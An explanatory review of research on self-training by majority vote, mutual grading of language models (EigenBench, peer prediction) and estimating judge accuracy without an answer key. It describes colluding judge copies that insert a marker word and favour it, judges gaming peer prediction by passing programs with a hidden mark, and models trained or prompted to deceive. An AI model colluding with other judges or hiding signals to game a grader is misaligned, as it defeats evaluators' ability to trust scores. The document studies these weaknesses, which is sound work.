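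Llama 3.2 3B, which had failed to improve under majority voting, did improve after it first trained on 43,500 worked solutions with correct final answers. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions, and no reasoning, did not help. The gains were larger when the model trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text as well as the worked solutions. So although the voting stage used no answer key, its success depended on solutions that someone had checked against one.

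### When wrong votes cancel out

Training with majority voting can fix problems that the majority initially gets wrong, although the two-answer model suggests it cannot. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way for 20 steps and tested it on 134 of the hardest problems in a standard math test, none of them chosen for training. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems. Afterward, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

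Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the whole batch of problems in each training step. The step adds up the changes computed from all the problems and applies the total to the shared parameters. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a wrong label has little effect on its own problem. The effect of many wrong labels depends on whether their errors push the model in the same direction.

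They express this as a formula for R, the size of the step's sideways error relative to the step that correct labels would produce:

R² = w × (e/g)² × [1 + (wB − 1)a] / [1 + (B − 1)b]

Here B is the number of problems in the batch, and w is the share with wrong labels. The typical size of the error from one wrong label is e, and the typical size of the correct change from one problem is g. The variable a measures how similar the errors from different problems are in direction, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and b measures the same for the correct changes.

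Larger batches average out unrelated errors but cannot remove errors that share a direction. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, e equals g, and b is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured in one case. If the errors are unrelated (a is 0), the sideways error is 22% of the correct step with 256 problems and 8% with 2,560. If a is also 0.02, the error is 35% with 256 problems and still 31% with 2,560.

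For the five models tested, the errors from majority voting were about as unrelated as those from random rewards. After correcting for sampling noise, Wilson and colleagues could not distinguish the average direction of training under voting from the direction under correct answers. To test the explanation, they also deliberately corrupted correct rewards. The table shows how closely the resulting direction matched the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 means the two are unrelated, and a negative value means the resulting direction pointed away from the correct one.

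| Share of rewards changed | Changed at random | Changed by a rule based on length |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(The correction for noise can produce values slightly above 1.) The rule penalized the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, so its errors favored short responses on every problem. Results from Rahman and colleagues also suggest that the number of errors does not by itself determine the outcome. The Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science when up to 70% of the labels were wrong, while Llama got worse when 50% were wrong.

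When models grade themselves by opinion, a judge that prefers its own style rewards that style on every problem, and that error does not cancel. Wilson and colleagues did not test this kind of self-grading, but they did test a reward model trained to score responses. Its direction matched the correct one at 0.98, slightly but measurably worse than majority voting.

Their explanation requires errors to be specific to individual problems, so it should fail for widespread misconceptions, which affect many problems in the same way. It also requires large batches of varied problems, fresh problems instead of repeated ones, and labels from the current version of the model. For their main model, the shared signal began to dominate at about 37 to 50 problems per batch. Shafayat and colleagues used 16, which may have made their runs more vulnerable, though the models differ and small errors can also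 average out over several steps.

Even under good conditions, training on the model's voted answers did not match training on correct answers over a whole run. After 20 steps, single-attempt accuracy on the standard math test had risen by 23.7 percentage points with voting and 26.2 with correct answers. The accuracy of a vote among 64 attempts had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with correct answers. Voting mainly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would already have reached by a vote.

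The runs were also too short to show whether collapse would follow. They covered 5,120 problems (20 steps of 256), while the DAPO run peaked after about 6,400 to 9,600. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues compared, errors already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The two findings are compatible if errors start out unrelated and a shared preference develops later, as *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* suggests.

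The studies conflict on whether to fix the labels before training or generate fresh ones during it. Shafayat and colleagues took all the labels from the original model before training began. This breaks the loop because later changes in the model can't affect the labels. Training stayed stable, with about the same accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that such labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the useful change. Fixed labels may be safer for a long run and fresh ones better for a short one, but neither study tested that directly.

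Other remedies keep the loop but try to weaken it. Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the one-third of DAPO problems with the strongest majorities. This selection needs no answer key, and it delayed collapse well beyond the usual point. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) keeps the vote but applies training only to the reasoning before the final answer. *JURY-RL*, subtitled "votes propose, proofs dispose", gives the final decision to an outside check.

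The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. The reward can't be used to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising through the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used their correct answers to find the step where accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was also close to its best at that step.

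## What does a score computed from mutual grading measure?

*EigenBench* weights the grades each model gives by that model's own score. Every score therefore depends on the others, but there is usually exactly one set of scores that satisfies the rule.

### One answer from a circular rule

The calculation uses a trust matrix, T, a table with one row per judge. Each row shows how that judge divides its approval among the models, in shares that add up to 1. If T_ij is the share that judge i gives model j, and t_j is model j's score, the rule is:

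t_j = t_1 × T_1j + t_2 × T_2j + … + t_N × T_Nj

The short form is t = tT. The scores also have to add up to 1.

Suppose A gives itself 0.9 and B 0.1, while B gives each model 0.5. A's score must equal 0.9 times A's score plus 0.5 times B's. That makes A's score five times B's, so A scores 0.83 and B 0.17. A plain average of the two judges' grades would give A 0.70.

A program can find the same answer without solving equations. It first gives the judges equal weights, so the first round of scores is a plain average. It then uses those scores as the new weights and repeats. A's score rises from 0.50 to 0.70, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.82, and each round removes 60% of the remaining distance to 0.83.

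This method is called EigenTrust. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published it in 2003 for file-sharing networks. Prost explains in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) that in those networks it also relied on some peers that were trusted from the start. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), a catalogue of network measures, relates it to PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links. EigenTrust treats negative trust as zero, so a peer gives the same share of trust to a peer it has found dishonest as to one it has never met.

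Other two-model matrices behave differently:

| Share A gives itself | Share B gives A | A's score, plain average | A's score, t = tT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first two rows differ only in how A grades itself. Grading itself higher raises A's score by 0.20 under plain averaging and by 0.33 under the circular rule, where a higher score also gives A's grades more weight. In the third row, A gives all its credit to itself and B gives A some, so A ends up with all the credit under the circular rule.

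When each of two models gives credit only to itself, any division of the score between them is a solution. A program that starts from equal weights will return 0.50 for each, but that number comes from the starting point and doesn't measure the models' quality. When each model gives credit only to the other, the only solution is a tie at 0.50, but the program may never reach it. If model A starts at 0.7, the scores swap between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. Excluding self-grades from a two-model pipeline creates this second case, so the solution is a tie however good or bad the models' work is.

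The Perron–Frobenius theorem gives conditions that rule out these problems. There is exactly one solution, with every score above zero, if a chain of trust leads from each model to every other. This means the models form one strongly connected component, which Tarjan's algorithm can check. If at least one model also gives itself some share, the repeated calculation reaches the solution from any starting point. Both conditions hold whenever every entry in the matrix is above zero.

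Unlike pass-or-fail verdicts, shares of this kind always have at least one solution. If A vouches for B and B rejects A, no pass-or-fail assignment is consistent, but with fractions both reports can consistently be rated "half sound". That solution is guaranteed by arithmetic and doesn't make the evidence any better.

### How EigenBench fills in the matrix

Chang and colleagues wanted to measure traits such as kindness, for which there is no agreed correct label. Their pipeline has five steps:

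1. Two models respond to the same prompt, usually a question from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They don't know the criteria, or that anyone will judge them.
2. A judge receives the unnamed responses and a list of values called a constitution. It comments on each response separately, then picks the better one or declares a tie. It does this in both orders, and opposite choices count as a tie.
3. A statistical model turns the choices into a list of numbers for each model, v_j, and another for each judge, u_i. The second list lets judges interpret the same constitution differently. Leaving ties aside, the odds that judge i prefers model j to model k are e^(u_i·v_j) to e^(u_i·v_k).
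4. T_ij is the estimated chance that judge i would pick model j's response as the best of all N.
5. The program solves t = tT and converts the shares to a chess-style rating, on which an equal share is 1500.

Step 4 makes every entry positive, so there is always one solution. Chang and colleagues interpret a model's score as the proportion of time it would spend as judge if each judge chose the model that answered best as the next judge, and this continued indefinitely.

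Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest kindness rating of the eight models, at 1551, and Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest, at 1435. These ratings correspond to shares of 16.8% and 8.6%, where an equal share would be 12.5%. The models' ratings of their own kindness poorly predicted their rankings. Grok 4 gave itself full marks but ranked sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked third despite giving itself the lowest mark of the eight.

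The scores respond to deliberate changes to a model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1426 on a constitution about being loving, the lowest of six small models. With the constitution in its prompt, it scored 1579, and a version trained on the constitution scored 1573. This is useful evidence because the researchers knew in advance which way the scores should move.

### Checks against people and an answer key

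Seven people, including members of the research team, judged the eight models' kindness on about 50 questions each. Chang and colleagues calculated how each person and each model would divide its trust, then added up the differences within each pair of judges. The total can range from 0, for identical judges, to 2. It averaged 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model, so they concluded that models approximate human judgments about as well as people approximate one another's.

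The published formula for the average distance between people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those zeros, the average distance between two people is 0.366, so the people disagreed with one another more than they disagreed with the models. Some of that disagreement must be noise, since each person's figures rest on only about 400 judgments, and this makes the result less impressive for the models. The test also compares individual judges, so it doesn't directly support the weighted score.

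A second check used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. Fifteen models answered them, and judges chose between pairs of answers without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking ordered 12 of the 105 pairs of models differently from a ranking by accuracy, which gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.77.

Eleven of those 12 errors were among the nine most accurate models, for which tau was only 0.39. Kimi K2, which was third in accuracy, came eighth in the peer grading. Peer grading separated strong models from weak ones very well but was much worse at ranking the strong ones.

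This check also provides little evidence for the circular weights. The highest-scoring judge counted only 1.6 times as much as the lowest, so a plain average would probably have given nearly the same ranking. Science questions also suit the premise that better models are better judges, because a model that knows the answer can recognize it, whereas a kind model won't necessarily recognize kindness.

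### Who else is in the population?

Because a score is a share of the population's trust, it can change when another model joins. The shifts Chang and colleagues found were small, but they can reverse a close ranking. In a group of four, Grok 4 scored 1501 on kindness and GPT 4.1 scored 1482. After two Claude models were added and the scores were rescaled for comparison, GPT 4.1 led by 1487 to 1478. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 1530 without Claude 3.5 Haiku and 1543 with it, while Haiku scored slightly lower with Sonnet present.

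A developer could exploit this by entering models that favor one another. Biologists call the equivalent in nature the greenbeard effect, after an imagined gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one. Chang and colleagues imitated it by telling copies of GPT 4.1 Mini to put the word "plebeian" in their responses and to prefer responses that contained it. They added as many as five of these copies to three ordinary personas of the same model.

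The copies' scores rose rapidly as their number grew. The three ordinary personas' scores hardly changed, even when the copies outnumbered them, but Chang and colleagues had rescaled those scores as a group. The result therefore shows only that the three kept their positions relative to one another, and they may still have lost ground to the copies. The copies sometimes ignored the instruction to favor their own kind. Chang and colleagues expect that a majority of copies would dominate the ranking if the prompt were more forceful.

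Weighting judges by their own scores, as t = tT does, can increase a larger camp's advantage. Suppose ten models are equally good, but eight belong to one camp and two to another, and all are equally biased, giving each member of their own camp nine times as much trust as each member of the other. Under plain averaging, each model in the large camp scores 10.5% and each in the small camp 8.0%. Under t = tT, the figures are 11.5% and 4.0%, a ratio of almost three to one.

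Prost notes that EigenTrust is vulnerable to people who create fake identities. In a ranking of models, the equivalent would be submitting several versions of the same model, which someone might do without intending to deceive.

### Are better models better judges?

The circular weights help only if high-scoring models judge better than low-scoring ones. Nordfors (2026) scored writing and judging separately in *The Metanym Game*. Twelve models wrote paragraphs with blanks and several sets of words to fill them. Each set made the paragraph a true description of a different, unrelated subject, such as bacteria following a chemical trail or a climber on a mountain. The models then graded one another's work for truth and five other qualities, including beauty.

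Nordfors used the grades for truth to score each model once as a writer and once as a judge. A judge scores highly if it agrees with other judges who score highly, so the judge scores are also circular, but a model's influence depends on how it judges, not how it writes. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first as a judge and fifth as a writer of true descriptions, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked sixth as a judge and second as a writer.

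Nordfors concludes that the premise behind *EigenBench* fails for facts, but the published scores suggest a narrower conclusion. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between writing and judging was 0.80, so weak writers were generally weak judges. Among the leading eight it was only 0.33. Weighting by ability may therefore be a reasonable way to discount the weakest judges but not to choose among the best. The judging scores are unstable, however, and one judge's score fell from 4.68 to 0.01 between runs.

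The overall score, which combines writing and judging, correlated at 0.98 with accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. The twelve models ranged widely in ability, from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which makes a high correlation easier to get, but the correlation was still 0.94 among the top eight. Nordfors weights judges by agreement only when they are grading facts. On matters of taste, judges may agree because they share a convention, and the weights would then reward conformity.

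*AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025) also gave more influence to models whose own answers scored well. In each of 40 rounds, one of twelve open models wrote a task, and all twelve answered it and graded the answers. The final ranking had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.64 with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 0.52 with GPQA. With a single judge, both correlations were 0.45. This supports using a panel, but testing whether the weighting helps would require a comparison with an equally weighted panel.

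The weights settled quickly, but they would settle even if every judge graded at random, because Loi and colleagues calculated each weight from a running average of past scores. By round 40, a new score can move that average by only one fortieth of the difference between the score and the average. Loi and colleagues describe the settling as convergence toward a consensus, though they acknowledge that the models could form an "echo chamber" and drift away from human standards.

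Other methods estimate a judge's weight from its verdicts alone. *Who can we trust?* (2026) gives more weight to judges with sharper and more consistent preferences. On a set of summaries that people had also rated, these weights had a correlation of 0.72 with how well each judge agreed with the human ratings. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) had 18 judges compare 45 models and found that weighting helped most when there were few judges or few comparisons.

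### Giving every judge the same vote

A pipeline can avoid the loop by ignoring the judges' own scores, as *Agents-as-Peers* did by taking a plain average. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic rank all six anonymized answers to each question. They gave each judge one vote and combined the rankings using the Kemeny–Young method, which finds the order that disagrees with the judges' rankings on the fewest pairs.

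(The method can still return several answers. If three judges choose the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the majority preferences form a preference cycle, and all three orders tie for best.)

Gao and colleagues compared the results with Chatbot Arena, where people choose between models' answers. On a set of general questions, the combined ranking's median correlation with the human ranking was 0.57, compared with 0.37 for the best single judge. Averaged over whole benchmarks, the correlation was 0.94 for school mathematics, 0.91 for creative writing and 0.71 for a Chinese exam. With only six models to rank, swapping two of them can change these correlations a lot.

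Equal votes also limited the effect of self-preference. On three sets of questions, a model's ranking of itself differed from its peers' average ranking of it by as much as 1.05 places, but including the self-rankings never changed a model's average position by more than 0.31 places.

Another approach corrects each judge's ratings before using them. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to adjust the ratings that ten judges gave ten models, using the judges' average as the target. The network's input includes how closely each answer resembles the judge's own, so it can learn to correct for a judge's preference for answers like its own. The target is computed from the unadjusted ratings, so the corrections do not feed back into it.

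| Ratings on 100 new prompts | Spread between judges | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 194.0 | 0.65 |
| Adjusted | 71.0 | 0.81 |
| Adjusted without comparing answers with the judge's own | 65.6 | 0.51 |

In the last row, the network did not have the information about the judge's own answer. It made the judges agree with each other even more closely, but they matched people less well than they did without the network. A team that looked only at the spread between judges would have chosen the version that matched people worst.

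The simple average of the ten unadjusted judges' scores had a correlation of 0.89 with human scores, higher than the adjusted judges achieved on average. The correction is therefore most useful to a team that plans to run only one judge, since a team that can run all ten may do better by averaging their unadjusted scores.

### Rewarding information instead of agreement

Judges rewarded for agreeing can earn the reward by always giving the same verdict, much as models trained on majority votes can settle on one answer. Peer prediction, which economists developed to collect honest feedback, instead rewards a judge for information that helps predict another judge's verdict.

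Suppose two judges, A and B, check programs, half of which work, and each judge is independently right 80% of the time. They agree on 68% of the programs. A third model, the predictor, initially assigns a 50% probability to B passing a program. Given that A passed the program, it raises this to 68%. A's reward is the base-2 logarithm of the new probability of B's actual verdict divided by the old one. A earns 0.44 if B also passes the program and loses 0.64 if B fails it, for an average gain of 0.10.

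Now suppose both judges pass everything. They always agree, but peer prediction gives them a score of zero because each judge's verdicts are already predictable without the other's. This is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither judge can raise its score by changing its behavior alone. If A starts giving honest verdicts, they won't help predict B's, because B still passes everything. Equilibria like this are called uninformative. A good reward rule can't always remove them, but it can give honest grading a higher reward.

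*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a rule with this property. If everyone starts from the same beliefs about how answers are related, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score, though some can give the same score. If both judges in the example reversed every verdict and the predictor knew it, they would still score 0.10.

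The guarantee also assumes that each participant can report only its honest answer or some altered version of it. Judges could instead pass every program that contains a mark the predictor can't see. If half the programs had the mark, A's verdict would reveal B's with certainty, and each judge would earn 1.00, ten times the reward for honesty. Prost likewise points out that peer prediction assumes raters don't collude.

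Qiu and colleagues extend the result to participants with different beliefs, provided there are enough participants and predictors. With four possible answers and fairly mild differences in belief (the two constants that measure variation add up to 1), their bound requires about 720 participants and 720 predictors to keep the possible gain from dishonesty below 0.1 with 95% probability. Far fewer may be enough, but their experiments often used a single predictor and two to four participants, so the theorem doesn't explain why those experiments worked.

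### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues applied peer prediction to answers instead of verdicts, using 37,079 questions from 85 fields. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The predictor, SmolLM, had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Llama's size. Training on direct grades from a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

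Small predictors were also better at exposing deception. A direct judge's grades were worse than guessing when the models prompted to deceive were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction worked with models more than 100 times the predictor's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on the participants, so a misleading answer hurts its predictions more and earns a lower score.

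However, a weak predictor seems to be necessary, not just a way to save compute. The next table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
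| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest predictor, correct answers tended to get lower scores than incorrect ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that correlations are always low when a continuous score is compared with a yes-or-no outcome, but this can't account for a negative correlation. They recommend testing candidate predictors on tasks with known answers, so the method needs some outside evidence to set up.

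The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The method could fail when many participants were deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

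### When the consensus tracks quality

In *EigenBench* and similar rankings, the score is a weighted consensus, and a short formula shows how it relates to quality. Let q_j be the share of trust that model j deserves, and let b_ij be judge i's error, the share it gives model j minus q_j. Since the weights add up to 1, the rule t = tT becomes:

t_j = q_j + t_1 × b_1j + t_2 × b_2j + … + t_N × b_Nj

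The score equals the deserved share plus the judges' weighted average error, so it is accurate only if the errors are small or cancel out under weights that the errors themselves helped to set. Compared with a plain average, the circular weights make the score more accurate when the highest-scoring judges make the smallest errors, and less accurate when a model scores highly because it or other judges are biased in its favor.

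Even an accurate score of this kind is relative. If all the models became equally less kind, their shares wouldn't change. A model rated 1551 did better than its peers, but we can't tell from the rating whether any of them is kind.

The first example, in which A gives itself 0.9 and B gives each model 0.5, can be interpreted in two opposite ways. If the models are equally good, A overrates itself, and the circular rule increases the error by raising A's score from 0.70 to 0.83 when it deserves 0.50. If A deserves 0.90, B underrates A, and the same increase makes A's score more accurate. The trust matrix is identical in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the matrix can distinguish them.

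## Can agreement among judges replace an answer key?

Individual verdicts have the same problem as the trust matrix. Suppose two judges check the same programs, each has a chance p of being right on any program, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree on 90% of the programs, then:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.9

This equation has two solutions, 0.947 and 0.053. Each judge is right about 95% of the time or about 5% of the time.

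Analyzing the verdicts more closely can't show whether the judges are usually right or usually wrong. Suppose 60% of the programs work and the judges are right 95% of the time. If every working program were broken and every broken one worked, 40% of the programs would work, and the same verdicts would be right only 5% of the time. This holds for any number of judges.

Researchers usually rule out the second answer by assuming that judges do better than chance. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) assume this for more than half of their classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) and explain that some such assumption is unavoidable.

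For most everyday tasks, it is hard to doubt that judges do better than chance. But judges can beat chance on a whole test and still do much worse than chance on part of it. For example, the models that checked Tang and Qu's English grammar test missed most of the wrong labels. A team that assumes its judges beat chance could therefore be wrong about the items it most needs to check.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

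Three judges are enough to estimate each one's accuracy separately. Write x for twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, so that x is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Write c for twice the agreement rate of a pair of judges, minus 1. If errors are independent and each judge is equally accurate on good and bad items, c is the product of the two judges' x values. For judges A, B and C, this gives:

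x_A² = (c_AB × c_AC) / c_BC

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so x_A² is 0.64 and x_A is 0.8. Judge A is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. (The mirror-image answer is 10%, 20% and 30%.)

Methods of this kind go back to Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate the error rates of people who record facts about patients when nobody knows the true facts. Their model lets a judge make different kinds of mistakes at different rates, such as passing many bad items but failing few good ones. A typical version works like this:

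1. Use the majority vote as a first guess at each item's true label.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key and estimate each judge's error rates from them.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each label is, so that more reliable judges count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is a loop, because the labels and the error rates depend on each other. It also has more than one solution, since reversing all the labels and error rates fits the data equally well. Starting from the majority vote makes the method more likely to reach the solution in which the majority is usually right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of how reliable individual verdicts are, also uses majority votes to choose between the two solutions.

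Dawid and Skene's method can settle on estimates that are better than any similar ones but not the best overall. Jaffe and colleagues avoid this for pass-or-fail verdicts by calculating the judges' error rates directly from how the verdicts of pairs and triples of judges vary together. If the judges' errors are independent, the estimated rates approach the true ones as the number of items grows, and quadrupling the number of items halves the typical estimation error.

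In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) estimated classifiers' accuracy without an answer key by combining agreement with logical constraints, such as the rule that an item cannot belong to two mutually exclusive categories. On four real data sets, their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy.

### Recovering a ranking

A team that only wants to find the best model may not need to know how accurate its judges are. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) worked out when judges' scores determine the true ranking, assuming there are enough questions to remove chance variation.

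With two score levels, such as pass and fail, one imperfect judge can be enough to rank models. Suppose a judge passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A model with 60% good answers gets a pass rate of 60%, and a model with 40% good answers gets 50%. Other error rates would change these figures but not their order, as long as the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones and has the same error rates for every model.

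The result holds even if judges favor their own answers, as long as there are at least two judges and four models, and each judge treats all models other than itself alike. Two models that are not judges then provide a fixed comparison, and each judge's verdicts show how the other judge's answers compare with theirs.

With three or more score levels, the scores do not always determine the ranking. The next table shows two models, each with 100 answers scored from 1 to 3, and two explanations of the same scores. In the first, the judge makes no mistakes, and in the second, it gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 3.

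| Model | Number of 1s, 2s and 3s from the judge | True average if the judge is perfect | True numbers if the judge underrates half the 3s | True average in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 60, 20 | 2.00 | 20, 40, 40 | 2.20 |
| B | 35, 35, 30 | 1.95 | 35, 5, 60 | 2.25 |

A is better under the first explanation and B under the second. In both, the judge treats the two models alike and never scores a worse answer above a better one.

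Vossler and colleagues explain the difference with geometry. With two levels, each model is a point on a line between the judge's pass rate for bad answers and its pass rate for good ones. Moving the ends of the line doesn't change the order of the points. With three levels, each model is a point inside a triangle whose corners show how the judge scores answers that truly deserve a 1, a 2 or a 3. The corners are unknown, and the same points can fit inside different triangles that imply different quality rankings.

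Adding judges doesn't solve this, because each judge brings another triangle with unknown corners. However, the theorem covers only what a team can learn from each judge's overall distribution of scores for each model. If the team keeps the scores for each answer, and three or more judges make independent errors, methods like Dawid and Skene's can often estimate the corners from how the judges scored the same answers.

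Even for two levels, the requirement that a judge's error rates stay the same for every model is hard to meet. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that error rates can depend on the record of an agent's actions that the judge reads, so rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. Suppose the judge above passes 60% of one model's bad answers because that model writes persuasively. If only half of that model's answers are good, it still gets a pass rate of 70% and ranks above the model with 60% good answers.

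### What happened on real benchmarks

Vossler and colleagues tested rankings on five benchmarks. For three of them, they deliberately used two modest judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to grade a wide range of models. They compared ordinary averages with a statistical method that allows for uncertainty about how good the judges are and how much their error rates vary between models. The table shows how well each ranking matched the true one and how many true ranks fell inside the 95% intervals. The intervals for the ordinary averages come from resampling the questions.

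| Benchmark | Score levels | Correlation, simple average | Correlation, with judge uncertainty | True ranks inside ordinary intervals | Inside intervals with judge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 56% | 89% |
| MMLU Pro | 2 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 47% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH | 3 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 37% | 74% |
| SummEval | 5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 73% | 92% |
| MT-Bench | 5 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

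Simple averages produced good rankings on most of the benchmarks, but the ordinary intervals were far too narrow because they account for chance in the choice of test questions but not for uncertainty about the judges.

The number of score levels evidently doesn't decide the matter alone, since two five-level benchmarks did well. On MT-Bench, the six models differed so much in quality that any plausible triangle would have given nearly the same order. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the models were close together. (The true ranking there is also less certain, because it came from model judges that had seen a reference solution.)

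When Vossler and colleagues allowed error rates to vary more between models, the rankings on GPQA, SummEval and MT-Bench hardly changed. On MMLU Pro, which has only two levels, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77. In another test, they simulated strong family preference on GPQA by changing most of the unfavorable verdicts that judges gave models from their own families. This lowered the simple average's correlation with the true ranking from 0.92 to 0.68.

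The symmetry between mostly right and mostly wrong judges also appeared in these data. One version of the statistical method did not assume that judges favor better answers. On MMLU Pro, it estimated that the judges passed 84% of wrong answers and 63% of right ones, and its ranking correlated at −0.89 with the true ranking. The reversed explanation fitted the scores as well as the correct one, so this was not a software failure.

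### Nine judges, two votes

Estimating accuracy from agreement depends on the judges making independent errors. Suppose A and B are copies of the same judge and are right 70% of the time, while C is an independent judge that is right 80% of the time. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 62% of items. Putting these figures into the formula for three judges gives A and B an accuracy of 100% and C an accuracy of 62%. C is the most accurate judge but ranks last because the formula counts A and B's shared errors as evidence of their accuracy.

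Judges that aren't copies of each other can still share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

Kohli recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey research converts this into a number of effective votes, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation:

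effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If every pair of nine judges' votes has a correlation r of 0.391, the average of the nine votes varies by chance as much as the average of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The nine judges would provide nine independent votes if r were 0 and only one if r were 1.

| Judges, with r = 0.391 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
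| Effective votes | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.52 | 2.56 |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, Kohli would have expected fewer than one such pair. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, so 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong, and the votes alone don't show which ones. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* points out that a common measure of uncertainty based on how votes split is zero for every unanimous panel, right or wrong.

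The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 94%. On three other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. That comparison slightly favors the single judge, because a team without an answer key wouldn't know which judge was best.

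Some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was the most common human one. But ambiguity can't explain the whole effect, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It had 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses and the correct choice is known. Its accuracy there was 92.7%, so a panel with few effective votes can still be usually right, but more judges of the same kind would add little.

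Kohli also estimated that panels of people provide about twice as many effective votes as the models. But the correct answer was whichever one most people chose, so a mistake shared by most people could not count as an error, while one shared by most models could.

### Can better methods correct for shared errors?

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors in Kohli's test. The correlation was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families, and the three most closely matched pairs each combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. The panel dates from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may have different correlations.

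Weighting the votes did not help much either. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the first set of sentence pairs, while a plain majority vote scored 72.0%. On another set, it scored 89.5%, compared with 88.7% for the majority vote. Giving more weight to judges that had done better on labeled examples made almost no difference. If all the judges make the same mistake on an item, no set of weights can recover the right answer.

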